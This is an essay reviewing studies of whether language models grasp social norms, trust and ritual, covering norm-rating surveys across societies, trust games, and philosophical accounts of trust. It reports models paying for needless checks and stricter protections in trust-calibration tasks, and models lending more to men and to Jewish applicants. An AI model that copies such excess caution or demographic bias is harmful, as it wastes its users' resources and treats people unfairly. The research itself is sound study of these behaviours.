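Language models are also well suited to estimating averages because they learn from text written by many people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* cites researchers who for this reason regard a model as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". The effects of each person's odd experiences and bad days largely cancel out in a crowd.

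Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that when people rate a behaviour as inappropriate, such as singing on a bus, they are estimating a shared standard rather than stating their own taste. The researchers cite research showing that people routinely try to infer others' attitudes when they make social judgements.

The defence is partly right, because a woman who loves singing can still rate it as out of place on a bus. But people also disagree about what the standard should be, and someone who thinks praying aloud in a park is proper may know that most people disagree. Strimling and colleagues accept that a future study should give people and models the same task. Until one does, the percentages don't show how many people know less than a model about what others think.

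Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, a blog post about the study, argues instead that the contest favours humans, because what people typically say defines the right answer. That gives people as a group an advantage, but it is much less help to the individual participants, whom the researchers were comparing with the model.

### Reading in church

GPT-4.5's largest error was about waving to a friend in one's own room. Its second-largest was about reading in church, where it estimated 2.73 and people's average was 6.43. The table gives each model's estimate for these and three other difficult scenarios.

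| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

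Strimling and colleagues suggest that most of the models interpreted "reading in church" as reading a book during the service, while people thought of hymns and prayers. They think people rated mumbling at the movies less harshly because it is a considerate way to talk there, and that films and novels may have led the models to rate kissing in cinemas too favorably. These explanations are plausible, but nobody asked the raters what they had pictured.

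The researchers see such errors as possible limits on what a system can learn from text. The models' errors tend to run in the same direction, with correlations between pairs of models from 0.29 to 0.60. But the waving error nearly disappeared in the three other models, and GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction about church, so neither error can reflect a fixed limit. Kissing and mumbling at the movies are better candidates for such limits, since all four models erred in the same direction on them.

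These mistakes also involve common situations, such as reading in a church or classroom, so they don't fit the prediction that models would fail on rare ones. The models have difficulty because a short phrase can describe two different acts. "Reading in a classroom" could mean a pupil following the set text or one reading a novel under the desk. Winch had argued that an observer needs to grasp the participants' rules to tell such acts apart.

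### Ninety societies

If these models' training text contains a lot of American writing, American averages are the easiest for them to get right. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested whether models also know how manners differ between countries. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 to +2.5. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated the average ratings in every society.

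A model can go wrong here in two separate ways. It can make societies too much alike, or it can mix up which ones are strict and which are relaxed. Here is an invented example with four societies' ratings of singing in a park:

| | Survey average | Model that makes societies too alike | Model that mixes them up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Society B | −0.5 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
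| Society C | 0.5 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| Society D | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Spread compared with the survey | | 0.4 | 1 |
| Correlation with the survey | | 1 | 0 |

Eriksson and colleagues measured the size of the differences between societies by dividing the spread (standard deviation) of a model's estimates by the spread of the survey averages. A result below 1 means the model's estimates vary less between societies than the survey averages do. The researchers measured the pattern of the differences by correlation, which is 1 if the estimates rise and fall exactly in step with the survey averages and 0 if there is no such relationship.

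The real models did badly on both. On average, the spread of their estimates was only 0.43 to 0.49 times the spread in the survey, or 0.47 to 0.54 times after allowing for chance variation in the survey samples. The correlations averaged between 0.23 and 0.33, and a correlation of 0.3 means the estimates account for only about 9% of the variation between societies.

Yet within a single society, the same models' estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. The two results are compatible because societies agree about so much. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, a post by the survey team, reports that people everywhere care about not harming others and about dignity on formal occasions, and mostly agree on which behaviour is suitable. A model that gave only the world average for each scenario would therefore score well in most countries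 without any information specific to them.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia make an especially clear test because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so differences in translation can't explain differences in their ratings. No model recovered the measured difference between the two countries. If a model had recovered it in full, the slope relating its estimates to the measured difference would be 1. The slopes ran from −0.02 to 0.10 when the researchers asked in English, and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic.

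Asking in the local language helped a little elsewhere. Across 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and made the models' estimates vary more between societies. In a check using Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, this variation matched real differences better than before in two models but not in the other two.

They also asked the models for ratings without naming a country. In three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the same model's estimates for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual answers, so the models seem to default to their own idea of American norms.

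The comparison with individuals also differed from the American results. On average across the 90 societies, the models were closer to the local average than 46% to 82% of local respondents, depending on the model. That share ranged from almost none in some societies to nearly all in others. These figures come from different scenarios and mostly different models, so they aren't strictly comparable with the American ones, but they suggest that the American results don't carry over to the rest of the world.

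The models' errors were smaller in more developed societies. But those societies also tended to have less unusual norms and sharper contrasts between good and bad behaviour, which made their ratings easier to estimate. Most of the link with development disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues took this into account. According to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*, a separate study of moral values found that models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimate those of others.

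The survey is an imperfect standard because its samples did not represent whole nations. On average, 70% of the respondents in a society were students. This doesn't seem to explain the models' poor results, because asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved them. Eriksson and colleagues leave open whether the models lack knowledge of particular societies or have knowledge that the question didn't bring out.

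Manners also change over time. For 26 of the societies, the researchers could compare the survey with one from about twenty years earlier, and they asked the models to estimate ratings for both periods. Guessing that everything had become more acceptable would have given the right direction of change for 56% of scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65%, and the other three models for between 46% and 52%. This gives some support to Collins's view that a group's unwritten rules are hard for outsiders to follow as they change.

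### Kissing, flirting and newspapers

The models were much better at telling societies apart on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's average correlation with the survey was 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking.

The survey had asked some respondents why someone might disapprove of a behaviour, offering answers such as "vulgar", "inconsiderate" and "senseless". The more often people chose "vulgar", the better GPT-5 did at identifying which societies accepted the behaviour. The researchers registered this as a prediction before testing the other three models, and it held for all of them. It also held after they adjusted for how much societies differed about each behaviour.

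Countries differ considerably on this subject. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, the 2025 report on the survey, found that societies with a more individualistic morality were generally more permissive, especially about behaviour people consider vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people also write about these differences more openly. A travel guide may warn couples not to kiss in public, and a newspaper may report a couple's arrest for doing so, but hardly anyone records whether people in a given country mind a guest reading the newspaper at the table.

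The explanation is provisional, because it rests on only 15 behaviours and the researchers couldn't inspect the training text. If it is right, the models know a foreign society's rules roughly to the extent that somebody has explained them in writing. That fits Collins's idea of relational tacit knowledge, which is tacit knowledge that could be written down.

### When somebody breaks a rule

Knowing a social rule includes knowing how people are likely to respond when someone breaks it. When a colleague takes credit for someone else's work, people know who might confront him, who will complain about him over lunch, and that a stranger who overheard would probably keep out of it. Social scientists call such expectations *second-order norms*, or metanorms. They also cover how people judge those who enforce a rule, such as whether a stranger who steps in is brave or a busybody.

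Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, collected 450 scenarios in which someone breaks a social rule and showed them to 871 people in the United States. Participants said what family and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers would and should do about it, and what everyone would feel. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Opus and three smaller models that anyone can download.

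People's answers depended heavily on how well the onlooker knew the offender:

| Expected reaction | Family and close friends | Acquaintances | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| Confront the offender | 35% | 12.5% | 8% |

The models expected far more punishment than people did, predicting too much gossip and too many confrontations. They agreed with people least in cases involving strangers, although some models did predict inaction more often there. When asked what onlookers should do instead of what they would do, the models favoured gossip less and confrontation more. People still preferred restraint, and thought gossip was wrong even though they expected it.

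The models also predicted less shame and guilt among family and close friends than people did. These feelings made up about 19% of the emotions people expected family and close friends to have, but only 4% to 11% of those the models predicted. A sister who hears that her brother has stolen from his employer may be angry with him, but she may also be mortified and try to pay the money back.

Rai and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including an excess of outrage in the training text and later training that rewards firm moral verdicts, but tested none of them. Their survey also measured what people expect, not what anyone actually did. The researchers note that people may overestimate how much others punish. If so, the models are even further from real behaviour than from the survey answers.

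It is harder to judge how to treat someone with a bad reputation. If a woman refuses to lend her ladder to a neighbour who never returns things, some people would call her unkind and others would say he deserved it. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models, mostly from 2023 to early 2025, thousands of stories in which one person helps another or refuses. All but one of the models agreed that helping someone with a good reputation is good and that refusing is bad. When the recipient had a bad reputation, most models still approved of helping, but they differed widely over whether refusing was acceptable.

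This part of the study had no human answers for comparison, and people might well disagree just as much. It does show that models can agree almost unanimously on simple cases while applying different rules. One model may consider only whether the woman helped, while another also considers whom she refused, and the two will give the same verdict unless the borrower is a bad one.

### Knowing the rule and living under it

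Rating scenarios tests recognitional grasp. The evidence that models have it is strong for everyday American manners, even after allowing generously for the easier task, but weaker for other societies. The models seem to know what counts as good manners in most places, along with a few famous local taboos, but not how to tell Algerian customs from Saudi ones.

Predicting how family, acquaintances and strangers will react is part of functional grasp, and the models were less reliable at this, even for Americans. Newer models may do better. The models' high scores on the ratings are also compatible with what Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding. A harder test would require a model to use a rule instead of rating behaviour under it. Scheutz's *Where Norms and References Collide* describes such a test for tasks like cleaning and tidying, in which a model must use what people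 would consider normal in that setting to work out which object a speaker means.

Better results on such tests would still not show that a model follows the rules it knows. Haggstrom criticises a blog post by some of Strimling's team for blurring the difference between knowing rules and following them, and quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with imperial China, which selected its officials partly by their essays on Confucian ethics. The essays identified candidates who could work out what the examiners wanted to hear, but did not reliably identify good people.

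Participant grasp also requires being accountable to other people. Many people break rules they know, but others can then hold them to those rules. A man who gave singing on a bus a 1 in the American survey might sing on one the next morning, and the other passengers could glare at him or tell him to stop. He might feel embarrassed, or retort that they were being stuffy. None of these experiments put a model in a position where it owed anyone good manners or was owed them.

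## Can a non-human mind understand trust?

Trust creates stronger ties than manners do. A man who sings on a bus may annoy the other passengers, but he doesn't betray them. When a homeowner gives his neighbour a spare key, he gives her power over him, and she takes on an obligation to him. Philosophers disagree about what trusting her involves beyond counting on her to water the plants. The answer affects how much a non-human mind would have to grasp to understand trust.

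### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier began the modern discussion of trust in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). She used the example of Immanuel Kant, who took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could tell the time by it. If he had overslept, Baier wrote, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. They relied on him, in that they planned around what they expected him to do, but they did not trust him to do it.

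Baier thought that trust adds dependence on the other person's goodwill. An owner who warns his neighbour about a hidden camera relies on her fear of getting caught, whereas one who trusts her relies on her wishing him well. Goodwill in this sense includes knowing what is welcome. Baier imagined someone who creeps up on you in a library and grabs you to teach you to be more careful. He means well but still breaches your trust, as the neighbour would if she rearranged the owner's kitchen to be helpful.

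The account of trust as reliance on another's goodwill has counterexamples. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient can trust a doctor who plainly finds her irritating. Richard Holton observed in 1994 that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Similarly, a burglar who tells a neighbour that he is the owner's brother, locked out in the rain, relies on her kindness without trusting her.

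Holton looked for the missing element in the person who trusts. Someone who trusts is ready to feel grateful if the other person comes through and betrayed if she does not. The philosopher P. F. Strawson had called such responses *reactive attitudes* in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). We have them towards people we deal with as fellow participants in a relationship, and tend to suspend them towards someone we are only trying to manage or treat. The owner who comes home to dead plants will be annoyed if an automatic sprinkler broke, but hurt if his neighbour didn't bother to water them.

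Holton also argued that people can decide to trust, although they can't simply decide to believe. His example is a shopkeeper who hires a man convicted of petty theft to work the till. She isn't sure he will be honest, but she treats him as someone who can be.

On Karen Jones's 1996 account, trust also involves an expectation about the trusted person's motive. The owner who trusts his neighbour is optimistic about her goodwill and competence, and expects the thought that he is counting on her to move her to act. A neighbour who waters the plants only because she likes gardening doesn't meet that expectation, even if the plants do well. On Katherine Hawley's account, which doesn't require a particular motive, the owner trusts his neighbour if he believes that she has made a commitment and relies on her to keep it. This also explains why distrusting someone is different from not relying on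 them. The owner doesn't rely on the postman to water his plants, but he doesn't distrust him either, because the postman never committed to doing it.

### Trust as a bet

The political scientist Russell Hardin required no such attitude. He held that "I trust you" means the same as "I believe you are trustworthy". For the economist Partha Dasgupta, trust consists of correct expectations about what other people will do, in situations where one has to act before one can check. Handing over the key is then a kind of bet. If p is the probability that the neighbour behaves well, G is what the owner gains if she does and L is what he loses if she doesn't, the bet is worth taking when

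p × G > (1 − p) × L

Suppose the plants are worth £40 to him and a burglary would cost him £2,000. He should hand over the key only if p is greater than 2,000/2,040, or about 98%. A system that could estimate probabilities and do this calculation would have everything the account requires.

The philosopher Lawrence Becker objected that this view eliminates trust by reducing it to either sound strategy or gullibility. The economist Oliver Williamson accepted much the same conclusion. He wanted to reserve the word "trust" for family, friends and lovers, and to describe other dealings as calculation.

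Treating trust as a bet also leaves out what trust expresses. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, imagines asking a stranger the way to the station, thanking her, and then asking the person beside her the same question. Asking twice makes you less likely to get lost, but it insults the first stranger. Similarly, an owner who asks a second neighbour to keep an eye on the first improves his odds but offends the first neighbour. A mind that understood trust only as a bet would see the second request as an easy precaution and miss the insult.

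### Trust as an end to questions

Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a form of trust that people can have towards objects as well as each other. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground, but he tests every step. On an ordinary pavement, he walks without thinking about the ground. Nguyen calls this unquestioning reliance trust, and says that people feel something like betrayal when solid-looking ground gives way. Although the ground has no obligations to them, they had made it part of their own activity, as they do with their hands or their memory.

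On this account, the owner trusts his neighbour if he can lie on a beach for a fortnight without thinking about the key. Nguyen thinks that people need this attitude because they have limited minds and can't keep checking everything. A mind that could check everything without effort would therefore seem not to need this kind of trust, though it might still notice that people trust in this way.

Counterexamples to every account of trust are easy to find. Simpson mentions a two-year-old who looks forward to her breakfast, trusting her father without any notion of obligation. Business rivals who secretly agree to fix prices may trust one another to keep to the deal without any goodwill. Simpson concludes that "trust" doesn't refer to one attitude, and Nguyen likewise says his account describes one form of trust among others. If they are right, a non-human mind might understand some forms of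 trust and not others.

| Account | What the owner of the key does | What a non-human mind would have to grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated bet (Hardin, Dasgupta) | judges how likely the neighbour is to behave well | probabilities, gains and losses |
| Goodwill (Baier) | counts on her wishing him well | people's motives, and which kindnesses are unwelcome |
| Readiness to feel betrayed (Holton) | would resent a breach, not just regret it | when resentment is deserved |
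| Responsiveness (Jones) | expects his dependence on her to move her | that one person's need can be another's reason to act |
| Commitment (Hawley) | relies on what she has undertaken | what she has undertaken, including things nobody said aloud |
| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | stops wondering about the key | when people stop checking, and why it shocks them to be wrong |

### Being trusted, trusting and understanding trust

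Whether a machine can be trusted, whether it can trust, and whether it can understand trust are different questions, though they are easily confused. On Nguyen's account, climbers trust their ropes, but a rope neither trusts nor understands anything. A two-year-old trusts her father long before she can tell a breach of trust from an accident. An embittered old man may trust nobody and still understand trust.

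Much of the literature on AI is about whether people can trust it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) responds to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to trust AI. Ryan lists five components of trust: confidence in someone, belief in their competence, vulnerability to what they do, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief that goodwill or a sense of obligation will move them. He accepts that people can be confident in an AI system, think it competent and be vulnerable to it. But he argues that a system without emotions or responsibility for its actions can't betray anyone, so people can rely on it but not trust it. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh had suggested that people may have a "quasi-trust" in machines that seem to them like social beings, but Ryan calls this misplaced trust.

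Sanford Goldberg holds that when people feel betrayed by a machine, the feeling is really aimed at its designers. Nguyen replies that a climber inspecting an old rope isn't wondering about the manufacturer's intentions, and that some machine-learning systems work in ways that even their makers don't understand.

Ryan's conclusion is about the attitudes that people may properly take towards AI, so none of this settles whether a machine could understand trust. However, if understanding betrayal required feelings and responsibility, which Ryan finds missing from AI, their absence would matter a great deal.

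### Betrayal from the outside

An argument to that effect might run as follows:

1. Anyone who understands trust must understand betrayal.
2. To understand betrayal, one must know what it is for someone to wrong oneself in this way.
3. Only a being that others can betray can know this.
4. Nobody can betray an AI system.
5. Therefore no AI system understands trust.

Step 1 is convincing if Baier or Holton is right about trust. If trust is instead a calculated bet, betrayal is just a lost bet, and the argument fails at its first step.

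Step 3 can't require having been betrayed. A girl whose family and friends have never let her down can still follow the story of Judas and understand why the kiss makes the betrayal worse. A defender of the argument has to say that it depends on her capacity to be hurt this way. But she has never been hurt this way, so the capacity can only help her through imagination. She wonders how she would feel if her best friend read her diary aloud to the class, and she answers from her own reaction. The disagreement is therefore over whether a being without such reactions could work out the same answers from what people report.

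People have written a great deal about betrayal in novels, letters, advice columns and court records. A careful reader with no feelings could learn from them that many people mind a small theft by a friend more than a larger one by a stranger, and that discovering a lie makes people go back over years of memories, wondering what else was false. Suppose a neighbour reads a man's letters and offers him £50 to make up for it. A reader who had understood these accounts would expect the offer to offend the man further, while one who thought betrayal was a kind of damage would expect him to accept or haggle.

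People blind from birth learn about colour in much this way, but unlike a language model, they share the rest of human life with the people who describe it to them. Models also underestimated the shame and guilt felt by an offender's family and friends, which is a weakness in an area close to trust.

Even a perfect reader would not know what betrayal feels like. But a judge can correctly decide whether a trustee misused a client's money without knowing that feeling. The judge does need to understand why the client's reliance on the trustee matters, but the argument doesn't show that he could learn this only if he could be betrayed himself. A being without reactive attitudes clearly cannot occupy the position of the client, who can complain on her own behalf and can forgive. The argument is therefore persuasive that such a being lacks a participant grasp of trust, but much less persuasive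 that it lacks a functional grasp.

### What an AI agent has to lose

Step 4 depends on how an AI system is vulnerable. The management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor them. An AI agent (a model with tools and a task to complete) can be vulnerable in something like this way. If it pays a supplier in advance and the supplier vanishes, the agent fails at its task.

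However, the money belonged to the agent's user or to a company, and they are the ones who will complain. The agent's developers may alter or replace it after such a failure, but this is bad for the agent only if it has interests of its own, which nobody has shown. A system that starts every conversation with no record of earlier ones also has no past friendship to reconsider, as a person does on discovering that a friend has betrayed them.

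Developers could change some of this by giving an agent a lasting memory, a budget it controls and a recognised way to lodge complaints. Others could then let it down in a fuller sense, though it would still be unclear whether it minded.

### The trust game

Economists measure trust with a game that Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. A sender and a receiver each start with 10 units. The sender chooses how much to give the receiver, the experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to give back.

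Suppose the sender passes over 5 units. They become 15, so the receiver now has 25. If she returns 6, he ends up with 11 and she has 19, and both are better off than at the start. If she returns nothing, he has 5 and she has 25. More generally, if he sends x and she returns a share r of the tripled amount, he finishes with

10 − x + 3rx

which is more than 10 only if r is greater than one third. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, cite a meta-analysis of games between people in which the average share was 37.2%. At that rate, a sender who risks 5 units gets back about 5.6, so trust pays, but only just.

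In a single round, a receiver who cared only about money would return nothing, and a sender who foresaw this would send nothing. Yet *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan, 2025) reports that people typically send about half of what they have.

The amounts people send don't measure trust alone, because people who are generous or enjoy gambling also send more. But fear of betrayal does play a part. In a 2004 experiment, Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser found that people wanted better odds to stake money on another person than on chance, even though the payoffs were the same. Someone who treated trust purely as a bet would have no reason to want better odds. A similar comparison would help show whether a language model treats trust as more than a bet.

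### Models as senders and receivers

The first results, now dated, come from *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025), which tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. In its version of the trust game, each player started with 12 points. In a single round, the models sent about half of their points, as people did. As receivers, they returned between 23% and 32% of all the points they held, compared with 17% for people. The human figures came from 82 women in an earlier experiment.

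The models differed from people mainly when they played several rounds with the same partner. When a receiver returned 10% more, human senders raised their next offer by about 14%. The models' offers barely changed, and Claude's tended to fall. But each model wrote the moves for both players, often for dozens of games in one reply. It therefore had no partner to trust, and the results show how it predicted a typical game would go.

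In early 2025, Li and colleagues gave models a separate partner, but it was a simple program that always returned 0%, 50% or 100% of the tripled amount. The game lasted ten rounds, with a fresh 10 dollars in each, and the researchers told some of the models to maximise their profit. The table shows what these models earned as a share of the most a sender could have earned.

| Sender | Partner returns 0% | Partner returns 50% | Partner returns 100% |
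|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| o3-mini | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

A sender who never sends anything keeps $100 over the ten rounds. The maximum is $100 with the first partner, $150 with the second and $300 with the third, so this sender would score 1.00, 0.67 and 0.33, the same scores as o1-mini. In its written reasoning, o1-mini treated the game as a single round, although the researchers had told it how many rounds remained. DeepSeek-R1 proposed sending a small amount first and more if the partner gave some back.

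The two OpenAI models could send money. When told to be helpful instead of to maximise profit, o3-mini scored between 0.92 and 0.98 with all three partners. It seems to have taken "profit" to rule out trust, which is a mistake about what trust is for. All these models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Yan and colleagues tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026, mostly on their expectations. Each model saw the results of five games and predicted what share the next receiver would return. The researchers used its prediction to generate five new results, showed it those, and repeated this 30 times. Because each batch is small, the starting numbers gradually lose their influence and the predictions come to reflect the model's default expectation. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to how people behave. GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast expected receivers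 to return less than people do.

Predicting returns is part of a functional grasp of trust, but it is different from repaying trust. When GPT-4.1 played the receiver, a forecast based on its own expectations correlated at 0.82 with the amounts it returned. A forecast based on human data did almost exactly as well, so the method added little to what the human average could already predict about the model.

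### Loans, managers and babysitters

People seldom trust someone who is only an anonymous player in a game. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) instead described particular people to 1,000 human participants and to five models, in 43,200 simulations. The participants and models decided, for example, how much to lend a business owner and how many hours to leave children with a babysitter. The descriptions varied how competent, kind and honest the person seemed, as well as their age, sex and religion.

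Competence and honesty increased trust in both models and people, but the effect was much larger in the models. On average, the models rated a competent senior manager 3.58 points higher than an incompetent one, while people rated the competent manager 1.57 points higher. In the donation scenario, the descriptions explained almost none of the variation in how much people gave. Lerman and Dover conclude that the models' trust resembles "pseudo-deterministic functions of the scenario descriptions".

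That phrase overstates the result. In a scenario about a trip guide, the same statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in GPT-5's answers. The comparison also favours finding consistency in the language models, as Lerman and Dover recognise. They ran the same model many times but asked each person only once, so the human answers also reflect people's different experiences of lending money.

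People who thought someone competent also tended to think them kind and honest. The models judged these three qualities more separately, as textbooks on trust do. A bank might prefer a loan officer who doesn't assume that a charming applicant is honest, so this difference from people isn't necessarily a failure to understand trust. The models' use of sex and religion is harder to defend, because neither is a reason to trust someone with a loan. Most of them recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman with the same description, and they favoured Jewish applicants by roughly $2,000 to $14,000, depending on the model.

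### When to check a partner

A good judge of trust also knows when to stop checking. In October 2026, Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested this with 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner. The model makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a check or take the job over. Every scenario states the probabilities and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best choice at each step by minimising

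cost of this step + expected cost of the remaining steps, if all later choices are the best ones

The share of scenarios in which a model got all three decisions right ranged from 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B to 96.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the models checked too much. Of 32 scenarios where it was best not to start with a test, Claude Sonnet 5 tested first in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, yet every model except Sol ran it. Gemini and Sonnet also chose more protection than they needed in a task about contracts. After a partner succeeded, they moved to a stricter contract when the basic one would have been enough. After a failure, they chose an expensive guarantee when the stricter contract would have been enough. Both models took the partner's performance into account but drew too cautious a conclusion from it.

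Some models also missed chances to learn about a partner through ordinary work. An owner who gives keys to two neighbours and comes home to healthy plants doesn't know which one watered them. In a similar scenario, two advisers each proposed a route. Reserving both routes cost slightly less at first than relying on one adviser (1.837 against 1.860), but it revealed only that at least one route had worked. Over all three steps, it cost more (9.282 against 8.681). Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to reserve both routes.

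Sol's result is strong evidence that a language model can handle trust as a calculated bet, at least when it is given the odds. Chu and Huang didn't give the tasks to people, who might well have done worse than most of the models. The study is less informative about the other accounts of trust. On Nguyen's view, a partner who keeps paying for needless tests hasn't begun to trust. The price of a test also usually leaves out its effect on the person being tested. A neighbour looking after a friend's plants might hand back the key if the friend demanded daily photographs of them.

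### Chimpanzees and their friends

Chimpanzees can play a version of the trust game with food, even though they can't explain what trust is. For *Chimpanzees Trust Their Friends* (2016), Jan Engelmann and Esther Herrmann observed 15 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Kenya for five months and identified a friend and a group member that was not a friend for each one. Each chimpanzee then chose between two ropes. One brought it a food it didn't much like. The other sent a much better food to its partner, who could send some back or keep everything. Each chimpanzee played 12 times with each partner, and it risked sending the better food more often when the partner was its friend.

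An earlier study by Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2015) found that chimpanzees adjusted to how reliably a partner returned food. However, the partner couldn't reach the food it returned anyway, so it gave up very little by being trustworthy.

On a more modest reading, these experiments show only that chimpanzees rely on their friends. A chimpanzee that has shared food and grooming with a companion for years has good reason to expect food from it, just as Kant's neighbours had good reason to expect him at the usual hour. It may also feel at ease near a friend, or mind less if the friend eats the food. The choice of rope is consistent with all of these explanations, and it fits the calculated-bet account without assuming goodwill or commitment.

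How a mind reacts to being let down would be better evidence, since Holton's test for trust is a readiness to resent a person but not a machine. A 2017 experiment by Engelmann, Herrmann and colleagues came close to testing this. Chimpanzees were more likely to refuse a poor food when a human experimenter handed it out than when a machine did, and the researchers interpreted the refusals as disappointment in the experimenter. A simpler explanation is that the chimpanzees had learned that people sometimes respond to a protest and machines never do.

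Even if the chimpanzees felt let down, nothing in these experiments suggests that they thought anyone had broken a commitment. They may trust their friends as the two-year-old trusts her father, without understanding what trust is. But a chimpanzee whose friend keeps the food goes without it, while the models in the trust games had no use for the points they risked.

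## Can a non-human mind understand ritual?

Taking part in a ritual involves more than performing its actions. Ritual looks like the easiest social practice for an outsider to copy, because people at a war memorial do the same thing every year, whereas what trust requires of a neighbour changes from day to day. But a man who dozes off during the memorial silence is as still as everyone else, and he is still missing part of the ritual. Anthropologists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about what he is missing, and so about what a chimpanzee or a language model would have to grasp.

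### What a performance commits people to

In *Ritual and Religion in the Making of Humanity* (1999), the American anthropologist Roy Rappaport defined ritual as a more or less unchanging sequence of formal acts and words that the performers did not entirely make up themselves. He argued that by performing a ritual, people publicly accept the order it belongs to, whatever they believe. A groom who privately doubts the idea of marriage while he says his vows is still married. Other people can see a performance but not a belief, so Rappaport thought a community could base obligations only on the performance.

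A rite doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The groom may be unfaithful within a month, but the wedding gives his wife grounds to say that he has broken a vow. Rappaport saw something similar among the Maring people of New Guinea in the early 1960s. Men from another group who danced at a festival were pledging to fight beside their hosts in the next war, and the pledge held however they felt about the dancing.

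On Rappaport's account, whether participants are sincere matters less than whether the rite binds them. This helps the case for a non-human mind, since nobody has to show that it feels devotion. But a rite can bind only someone who can take on the commitment. The British philosopher J. L. Austin, whose work on promises and vows Rappaport used, mentioned a saint in a French novel who baptises penguins. The saint says the right words and means them, but the baptism still goes wrong. To understand ritual in Rappaport's sense, an outsider has to know what a performance commits people to, who can hold them to it and what would make it void, all of which a scholar can know about a religion she has never joined.

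### Acting as if

In *Ritual and Its Consequences* (2008), Adam Seligman, Robert Weller, Michael Puett and Bennett Simon argue that ritual creates a shared "as if". A diner who says "please" to a waiter speaks as if the waiter were free to refuse. Both know he isn't, so the diner deceives nobody, and the waiter gets some of the respect that people owe someone who has a choice.

A diner who politely asks a waiter for soup speaks as if the waiter were free to refuse. A non-human mind could take this literally and conclude that waiters often refuse. It could also notice that the waiter isn't really free to refuse, and drop the polite wording as pointless. To understand the practice, it would have to see why people keep up a pretence that none of them believes. Similarly, a widow at her husband's grave may tell him about the grandchildren without believing that he can hear her.

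Puett is a historian of China, and the idea has a precedent in Xunzi, a Confucian philosopher of the third century BCE. Xunzi wrote that people serve the dead as if they were alive. He thought the wise understood this as a human practice, while common people thought they were serving ghosts. He believed that rites trained feeling, and that without them some people would forget a parent by the evening of the day the parent died, while others would never stop grieving. A fixed mourning period, which ran into the twenty-fifth month, gave forgetful people a standard to meet and inconsolable people a date to stop.

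Xunzi also observed that a bird that has lost its mate will return to its old haunts and cry out before it can bear to leave. He thought animals have the feeling from which mourning grows but no rites to shape it. A language model, by contrast, can recite any mourning rite that people have written down, but nobody has shown that it grieves. If Xunzi is right, going through the rite couldn't do for a model what it does for a daughter. The model might still understand what the rite does for her, and advise her not to cut her mourning short.

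### Steps with no evident purpose

The psychologist Cristine Legare and the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse start from how people learn rituals. Someone who watches a cook asks what each step is for and leaves out the ones that do nothing. But if she watches a priest walk round an altar three times, she doesn't expect to find out how the third circuit works, so she has no basis for leaving it out and copies the whole sequence faithfully. In 2012 Legare and André Souza published a study of *simpatias*, formulas that Brazilians use to give up smoking or find a partner. People judged a formula more effective if it had more steps, more repetition and exact times for performing it.

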